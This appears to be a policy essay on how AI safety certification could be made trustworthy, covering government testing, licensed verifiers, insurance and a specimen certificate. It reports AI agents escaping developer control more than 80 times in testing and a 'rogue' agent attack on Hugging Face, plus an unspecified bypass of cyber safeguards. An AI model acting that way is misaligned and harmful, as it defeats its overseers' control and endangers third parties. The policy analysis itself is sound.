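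Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

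While Fable 5 was still off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to stagger the release because the government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available. OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June and said it expected a general release within weeks. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, so the request cannot have followed the framework's procedures.

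Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and discussed it with AI companies on 4 August. Those companies agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that had not been briefed faced a difficult choice about whether to join.

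The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

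That autumn Trump put a new Super Intelligence Force in charge of coordinating federal work on AI. He and the heads of several AI companies also signed a voluntary accord in which the companies agreed to work with independent auditors. These changes gave the White House a larger role, but by December there still seems to have been no public standard for releasing a model.

### Was this an unofficial licence?

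OpenAI called its limited release voluntary, and the June order gave nobody the power to forbid a wider one. But the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. According to The Information, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that complying was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible, which suggests he expected a longer delay if OpenAI refused.

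If the source was right, GPT-5.6 needed something very like a licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already noted in June, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that the order was voluntary in form but created a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

In some ways OpenAI would have been better off under a formal licensing system. A company that applies for FDA approval knows what it has to show, and after 1852 a steamboat owner who failed inspection received written reasons. A developer asked informally to wait has no published criteria to meet and no refusal to appeal. Officials can also treat two companies differently without having to explain why. Large developers can contact the White House, but a small one may not know whether its next model is covered.

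The case for discretion is that a model may cause harm before officials can write a rule. Suppose officials learn that strangers can use a new model to break into hospital computers. A public rule could take months to write, and by then attackers might have used the model thousands of times. A detailed standard written in 2025 might not have covered the problem either. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that if the government published its cyber tests, attackers could use them to evaluate and improve their own systems. Developers could also train a model to do well on the published questions, much as Volkswagen designed its cars around a known test.

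This is a good argument for acting quickly and keeping the test questions secret, but it does not justify the government hiding who makes the decision, how long it can take or how a developer can challenge it. Campus Technology adds that keeping the whole process confidential makes it hard for customers and smaller developers to judge whether officials apply the rules consistently.

Even if the danger was real, export controls were a poor way to address it. An American criminal could have used the same weakness in Fable 5, while Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have helped to fix it, lost access. Perhaps the department used the only power it could find in time. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. That could mean that Anthropic fixed a serious problem quickly or that officials overreacted, and outsiders cannot tell which without the evidence.

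Discretion seems defensible in June, when the government had no framework and may have faced an urgent problem. It is much harder to defend after August, because officials had written a framework by then and chose not to publish it.

### How a test comes to look like approval

OpenAI's launch announcement claimed less about the government's role than some of the reporting did. OpenAI said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government and was starting with a small group of partners whose participation "has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government had approved their participation. Constellation Research's title, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, implies that a final approval was still to come.

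OpenAI's announcement did not say that GPT-5.6 had passed a test or been approved. Officials had approved a list of customers because they were worried about what the model could do, and such a restriction is closer to a warning than to an endorsement. Yet a hospital manager who read that title and later saw GPT-5.6 on general sale would reasonably conclude that the government had approved the model.

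British buyers can make a similar mistake. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that procurement teams may at first have found the institute's existence reassuring, although they still have to check for themselves that a service works as intended. The institute's disclaimer is clear, but a purchasing manager who sees "tested by the UK government" in a brochure may not read the disclaimer, just as French shoppers may not have known what S.G.D.G. meant.

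Under a voluntary agreement, a developer could in principle receive a worrying report from the government's test, release the model unchanged and still say truthfully that the government had tested it.

The hospital should infer nothing from a release that follows government testing if officials would have allowed it whatever they found. After June it is hard to believe that they would have, since they had shown that they could stop a model. Oddly, this means that buyers can infer more from a release if the system really does work as an unofficial licence.

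However, the government's test covers only the dangers that officials look for, and the June order covers only cyber capabilities. Suppose one in five unsafe models is unsafe because it is too useful to hackers, and officials stop all of these but none of the others. The false-pass rate for safety in general is then 0.80. With the figures from the earlier example, a pass should raise a buyer's belief that the model is safe from 0.90 to only about 0.914. The test also does not check whether the system will leave an allergy out of a patient's summary.

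The American government also sometimes tests AI for its own use. The centre has an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. An agency's decision to buy a system may be useful evidence for a hospital, but a system that is safe in a tax office could be dangerous on a ward.

### What only a government can do

A government can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. A biologist outside government may recognise that a model has described part of a dangerous procedure but not know whether it has solved the hardest step. Government specialists may know, and can discuss it in a secure building. NIST's centre mainly leads unclassified evaluations, but experts from other agencies can take part, and the NSA has the secret cyber benchmark.

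Governments can also pay for tests that developers have not seen. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the data company Scale AI describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built with the centre. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale keeps them private so that models cannot learn the answers. It tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

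A government tester does not need fees from the developer, so it has less reason than Gujarat's factory auditors had to please the company it examines. But it still needs access to models, and a developer that disliked a report could refuse to supply its next one unless it feared that refusing would provoke an export ban. The centre is also meant to be industry's main contact in the government and to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its staff may find it awkward to publish a damning report on an American company while helping that company sell overseas.

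The centre is also short of money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). At the prices Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level of assurance, its whole budget would pay for 17 to 33 assessments a year, with nothing left for research. The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. One director lost the job within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was standing in.

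The British institute has a larger budget than the American one, but that does not establish what a test proves. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between the British and American tests. If one institute finds a serious danger and the other does not, a buyer cannot tell whether the model changed or the testers asked different questions.

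Political direction may be the most serious threat to the American centre's credibility. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, because greater influence would also make the centre more worth controlling.

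Published results would help outsiders notice interference, as they do with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data. The AI centre, however, stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August Congress was asking why. That autumn the centre issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training, but a buyer cannot use general guidance to compare two models.

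## How could certification of AI safety cases be made worth trusting?

Government testers can do without developers' fees, while private verifiers need clients. But politicians can put pressure on government testers more easily. Reformers disagree about who should pick and pay the certifier, and who should lose money when it is wrong. They have written much less about the wording of the certificate, which is the only part most buyers will see.

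### Letting developers choose a licensed verifier

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide what results they want and leave private regulators to work out how to achieve them. For example, a government might require a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve this, and every carmaker would have to hire one. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), already proposed licensing several regulators in each field so that they would compete.

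Suppose a legislature limits how much help a system like the hospital's may give to someone trying to grow a pathogen. One verifier hires people to attack the safeguards twice a year, while another writes software that attacks them every night. If the software meets the government's target at a lower cost, developers will switch to it, and no official has to predict which method will work better.

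The main argument for regulatory markets is that legislators know too little about AI to write detailed technical rules, while engineers have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. The legislature would therefore set the acceptable level of risk, and engineers would work out how to meet it. Both authors have some stake in the idea. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy such services. Gillian Hadfield, according to the Governor of California, was one of the four experts who advised on the state's November report.

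Scholl objects that verifiers would compete on speed and cost. Developers want their certificates quickly and cheaply, so a verifier that did more than the government's minimum would lose clients. In many markets, buyers counter this pressure because they want strict checks. Someone buying an office block, for example, wants a strict fire inspector because they would suffer if it burned down. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI system falls on other people, so some buyers might prefer a lenient verifier that lets the developer concentrate on new features.

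Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit the results of private regulators, with the power to withdraw their licences. This works when failures are common enough to count. Officials can compare how often cars crash under two private regulators, but they cannot judge two verifiers by how many biological attacks each failed to prevent, because with luck there will be none under either. The hospital could therefore expect such a market to work better for missed allergies than for pathogens.

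In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which backs competing verifiers, calls for compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary injuries and damage. It accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. The paper also compares AI companies' proposals. Anthropic's includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator, whereas OpenAI's would let each developer hire its own auditor.

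Governments could also change how verifiers are paid. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a regulatory market and warns against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave just well enough for the scrutiny they face, so regulators would earn nothing by looking harder. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. To find what they missed, somebody has to repeat part of their work, as the independent engineers did in Gujarat.

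### Letting someone else choose

California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page report's concern that auditors assess risks accurately and not provide "regulatory theater". Auditors face pressure even at a non-profit. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports.

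If the state assigns the verifier, a developer cannot dismiss a strict one or promise more work to a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. That is a real drawback, but officials could send more work to the verifiers whose findings are most often confirmed when someone repeats the tests. A more practical difficulty is that only one or two groups may be qualified to examine a particular danger. The developer also still controls the documents and could take weeks to answer requests from a verifier that has just written a harsh report, so verifiers would need a legal right of access.

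*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a central federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign the audits. Pooling the fees would give new audit firms a steadier income, and no auditor would have to negotiate its pay with the company it was examining. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors under government oversight are now a better choice than direct testing by officials.

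The clearinghouse's weak point is that developers can choose whether to join. Careless developers could stay out, or join for the badge if the checks were easy, as happened with TRUSTe's privacy seal. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory. It would be harder to protect the clearinghouse from the political influence that the Federation fears elsewhere in government.

### An industry body

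In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

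Such a body could start work sooner than a new government agency. Its members have the money, the computers and most of the experts, and they could update a test within weeks when a new danger appeared.

But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while three or four companies would dominate an AI equivalent. They might choose tests that their own models pass and a newcomer's fails, or go easy on a rival that will judge them next year. Elon Musk's suggestion that AI companies test one another's models has the same problem, although a rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. FINRA also works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overturn its decisions. Without such a regulator, the AI body would be closer to a trade association.

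Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix whatever the testers find, and clear responsibilities. Otherwise, she said, it could become a "checkbox exercise". Her point applies to every arrangement here, but especially to one in which the companies that run the tests would also have to fix the problems they find.

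### Government first, verifiers later

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants government examiners inside every leading developer from the start. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* compares them to the teams the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets federal standards. Private verifiers might later take over much of the compliance checking. The government would always decide whether a framework was adequate, because ARI regards that as a question of public policy.

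The handover would happen separately for each kind of risk, and only once the regulator had certified that enough capable verifiers existed. At first the government would examine a developer alone. Then a verifier chosen by the developer would join it. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, but the government would still do a share of all examinations itself. All fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, and would make verifiers rotate.

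Having two examiners look at the same risk is probably the best idea in the plan, because it gives the public some evidence about the false-pass rate. If government examiners found serious faults in ten systems and a verifier had passed six of them, that verifier's false-pass rate would be about 0.6, assuming the examiners were right. With so few developers, collecting even ten cases would take years, but no other proposal would produce this figure so directly.

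The case against direct examination is that governments can be slow and political. *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for compulsory vetting before release and compares government testers with licensed verifiers. Government testers can use classified information more easily, but agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while new AI models appear every few months. A president could also misuse the power to block a release. Sexton writes that the export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came after another company tipped off officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations.

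Sexton sees different dangers in private verifiers, which could end up approving whatever the companies that pay them submit. He also points out that the federal bills to license verifiers don't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. Whichever route Congress takes, he wants the government's testing centre to have at least $100 million a year, several times its current budget.

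ARI's order of events seems right for catastrophic risks because it does not rely on a market of verifiers that may never develop, though Congress would have to fund it and officials would have to resist the White House. If Congress will not fund it, the next best option seems to be verifiers who are assigned to developers, paid from pooled fees and given a legal right of access. Developers should have the most freedom to choose their own verifiers in areas where failures are frequent and buyers can see them.

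### Who loses money when a certificate is wrong?

A certifier that is free to be strict may still be lazy, as some of New York's salaried steamboat inspectors were. One remedy is to let victims sue the certifier. ARI would allow this once verifiers' examinations are "load-bearing", meaning that the public relies on them because the government no longer does the main check itself. Until then, ARI might relax verifiers' liability to help the market start. It would not give developers legal protection for passing an examination.

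The threat of a lawsuit gives a verifier a reason to be careful, and a successful lawsuit compensates the victim. But most verifiers are small. If a non-profit with $20 million carelessly passes a model that causes $10 billion of harm, the victims can recover at most 0.2% of their losses from it. Damages of $20 million would already bankrupt the non-profit, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $20 million one. The risk of being sued might also drive some good assessors out of the field, while firms with nothing to lose stay.

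Regulators can revoke a verifier's licence before anyone is hurt, for example if a repeat test shows that the verifier invented its results. That is a big advantage over lawsuits when the harm is rare. However, if there were only three verifiers, closing one might leave developers waiting months for an assessment, and the verifiers would know this. Governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms for much the same reason. ARI's plan to accredit verifiers separately for each kind of risk would help, because a regulator could stop a firm from assessing cyberattack risks without closing the whole firm.

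A third group of reformers would rather rely on insurers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argues for compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that mistakes a careless developer for a careful one charges too little and bears the loss itself, much as Hartford did with boilers. The developer's premium would then replace a pass mark.

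LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes the wider case for liability, arguing that what a company may have to pay rises with the risk it creates, and that the company, which usually knows its own system best, can choose the cheapest effective precautions. LawAI adds that an insurer may have more reason to pay for safety than its client. For example, fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, which doesn't benefit the owner but does benefit a company that insures the whole street.

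Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a bolder scheme in which each AI developer would pay part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophes. Developers would have a financial reason to watch one another, and might set up a shared insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Their engineers could judge a rival's safeguards better than an ordinary insurer could. But developers might also use the arrangement to learn a rival's secrets or keep newcomers out.

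### Can insurers price a rare catastrophe?

An AI insurer would have less experience to learn from than Hartford, which insured thousands of boilers and saw some explode every year. The AI insurer would have only a handful of frontier developers as clients and, hopefully, no catastrophes to study.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, each developer's premium has to be at least $100 million a year to cover the expected loss. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, $10 million is enough. Now suppose five developers go ten years without a catastrophe. The chance of this is 95% at the higher risk and 99.5% at the lower one, so the insurer learns almost nothing about which premium is right.

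An insurer that underestimated the risk of rare losses could charge less than its competitors and appear to have judged the risk well for decades. Having its own money at stake does not guarantee that an insurer will judge such losses well. The American insurer AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 after selling protection on mortgage securities. Competing insurers could therefore end up as lenient as competing verifiers.

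Insurers also need to know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they often cannot tell which AI models a client runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a good way to verify clients' controls. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is more hopeful, because some small AI companies already have to adopt an insurer's safeguards to win business customers. But it accepts that insurers can't properly reward safe behaviour until somebody can model the risks of frontier systems.

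No ordinary insurer would cover the whole $100 billion, and one that covered only the first $1 billion would have no reason to care about losses beyond that. Trout (2024) points out that governments have traditionally stepped in when a risk was uninsurable. The United States backs insurance against terrorism and limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. A similar scheme for AI could compensate victims, but taxpayers would carry most of the risk, and developers would have less reason to be careful unless the government charged reckless ones more.

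Developers could also raise the money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which a regulator could make a condition of a developer's licence. Investors might put $500 million into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest for taking the risk. Investors lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurs, and otherwise get it back. The money is set aside from the start, and the interest rate roughly shows outsiders how dangerous investors think the developer is. But investors know no more about the model than insurers do, so they too would want an outside assessment before pricing the bond.

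Insurance therefore looks most useful for harms that happen fairly often, such as medical errors and small break-ins by AI agents. For catastrophes, insurers and investors would themselves need a reliable certifier, so they could not replace one as some reformers want.

### What the California lawsuit shows

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety. The suit involves no safety certificate and relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

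Lecher (2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) reports that the state wants civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's business practices. The Associated Press (2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*) reports that it also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

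The threat of liability can produce evidence that voluntary access has not. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the state's inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered.

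But it produced only a little of that evidence, four months after the attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If the state is right, an injured patient with one lawyer would probably learn no more.

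An examiner with good access before July could have recorded which safeguards OpenAI was using and what its staff knew about the weaknesses. That record might have helped the state show that the attack was foreseeable, or helped OpenAI show that it had taken reasonable care. Liability therefore works better with certification than without it. But employees who expect a report to appear in court may tell the examiner less.

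### A specimen certificate

Even a careful, independent certifier can mislead the hospital if it writes only "Safety case certified". The table shows what it could write instead. The product and the findings are invented.

| Line | Specimen entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Record summariser, version 3.2, used through the hospital's login with all safeguards on, as set up on 1 December 2026 | The certificate covers every version, including one without safeguards |
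| Use | Summaries of adult patients' records, for doctors who can also open the full record | The system is suitable for children, or for patients reading at home |
| Claims checked | (a) In 5,000 records, the summaries left out 4 recorded allergies. (b) Two teams attacked the safeguards for 400 hours and found no repeatable way to get detailed help with growing a pathogen | The summaries are always right, and nobody can misuse the system |
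| Access given | The product with and without safeguards; 12 of the 20 internal documents requested; six employees, two of them chosen by the verifier | The verifier saw everything it wanted to see |
| Assurance level | AAL-1, limited. This grade describes the depth of the assessment | The grade measures how safe the system is |
| Claims not checked | That nobody can steal the model; that the safeguards cover other customers and the maker's own staff; that the remaining risk is acceptable | Anything the certificate leaves out must be fine |
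| Dissent | One of five assessors thought 400 hours too few to support claim (b). The maker replied that earlier attackers had succeeded within 50 | The experts all agreed |
| Choice and payment | A state office assigned the verifier and paid it from a common fund | The maker hired a friendly verifier, or the verifier worked for nothing |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027 | Last year's assessment applies to today's product |
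| Events that void it | A new or retrained model; weaker safeguards; a new use; a known bypass left open for seven days; evidence that the maker withheld something relevant | The certificate is good until it expires, whatever happens |

The numbers under "Claims checked" are more useful than the word "accurate". Four omissions in 5,000 records is a rate of 0.08%, although with so few omissions the true rate could be about 0.2%. A hospital that produces 50,000 summaries a year should therefore expect around 40 missing allergies, and perhaps 100. It can then judge whether its doctors will catch them.

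Claim (b) is narrower than the maker's claim that nobody can use the system for dangerous purposes. It covers only what two teams failed to do in 400 hours. A better team might succeed, so the certificate should state both the time spent and any dissent. One stubborn assessor could always dissent, but readers can judge whether the objection has merit if the certificate includes a short reason for it and the maker's reply.

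The certificate lasts only three months because models change often. If updates carry the 1% monthly risk assumed earlier, a buyer's confidence would fall from 97.7% to about 95% by the time the certificate expired. Repeating the full assessment every three months would be far too expensive, so the verifier would normally check what had changed and renew the rest.

The list of events that void the certificate also needs care. If every update voided it, makers might put off urgent repairs, and hospitals might keep an old version just to stay certified, as could happen with Windows 2000. The specimen therefore lets the maker strengthen a safeguard without losing the certificate. The maker would still have to report each change, and the verifier would check a sample of those reports to confirm that the safeguards had been strengthened. A public online register could show whether the certificate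 was still valid, because nobody can recall printed brochures that advertise it.

### Grades or a pass mark?

A hospital manager with fifty products to buy may not read ten lines about each one. A simple pass is easy to understand, and a purchasing rule can require it. It also stops a maker from advertising its best grade and leaving out the others. These are strong arguments for a simple pass when the standard is well tested and most buyers need the same thing.

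A pass mark also doesn't show how close the result was. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard for generative AI under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. If a tester asks 500 questions that the model should refuse, a model with a true refusal rate of 95% passes only about half the time. A model with a true rate of 93% still passes about one time in twenty, so its maker could keep retesting small variations until one passed. Once a model has passed, its maker gains nothing from raising its refusal rate to 99%.

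Grading assessments by depth rewards extra effort, but many buyers would take "AAL-3" to mean that a product was safer than one marked "AAL-1", rather than more deeply assessed. Combining depth and safety in one score would be worse, because a shallow assessment of a good system and a deep assessment of a mediocre one could receive the same number.

It would probably be better to report the results and the depth separately, and let whoever bears the responsibility set a minimum for each. A hospital group could insist on AAL-2 and an omission rate below 0.1%, while a tax office might accept lower standards. Busy managers would still get a yes or no from someone who knew what the system was for.

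### How much to publish?

Publishing a certifier's reports lets other experts check its work and lets buyers compare certifiers. It also makes a bad result harder for a politician or developer to hide. But a complete report on the hospital's system could show a criminal how to get past its safeguards and reveal the developer's trade secrets to competitors.

Certifiers could publish how many serious faults they found and whether they had confirmed the repairs, while keeping the successful attacks confidential. Even disclosing that an unrepaired fault exists helps criminals know where to look, so security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a fault before they publish it. A certifier could do the same, and suspend the certificate in the meantime if the fault was dangerous.

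Secrecy is less worrying if someone other than the developer controls it. ARI would have developers file confidential reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, with public summaries of the parts about safety and oversight. A similar rule for safety cases would give a regulator the full text and let it approve each deletion. The public version could then show how much was missing and whether the reason was security or trade secrets. This would help readers judge when to be suspicious, though they would still have to trust the regulator.

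### Should certification wait?

Even a well-drafted certificate may do harm if the tests behind it are poor. Suppose the hospital will buy a system only if it is at least 95% confident that the system is safe. On the earlier figures, a certificate raises its confidence from 90% to 97.7% because it assumes a false-pass rate of 0.20. If the true rate is 0.80, its confidence should rise only to 91.4%. The hospital then buys a system it would have rejected if it had known the true rate or seen no certificate. Nobody can yet measure the false-pass rate for frontier AI, so nobody can rule this out. A certificate is also hard to get rid of once laws and contracts require it, as buyers of security chips found.

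Advocates of certification can reply that buyers are already adopting AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims still depend on the company's own tests or on outside assessors the company selected. A certificate could add little false confidence at a hospital that already takes the maker's word, and a list of what nobody has checked might make the hospital more careful. Assessors also learn by assessing. METR and Redwood found serious flaws during three weeks at OpenAI, even though they had no settled science of measurement.

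The reply justifies starting the examinations now, but not a one-word mark of safety or legal protection for developers that earn one. As Sexton writes, deeming a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". A verifier can already truthfully say that two teams spent 400 hours trying to break version 3.2 and failed. Before it could responsibly tell a hospital that the system was safe, it would need to know how often its examinations pass unsafe systems.
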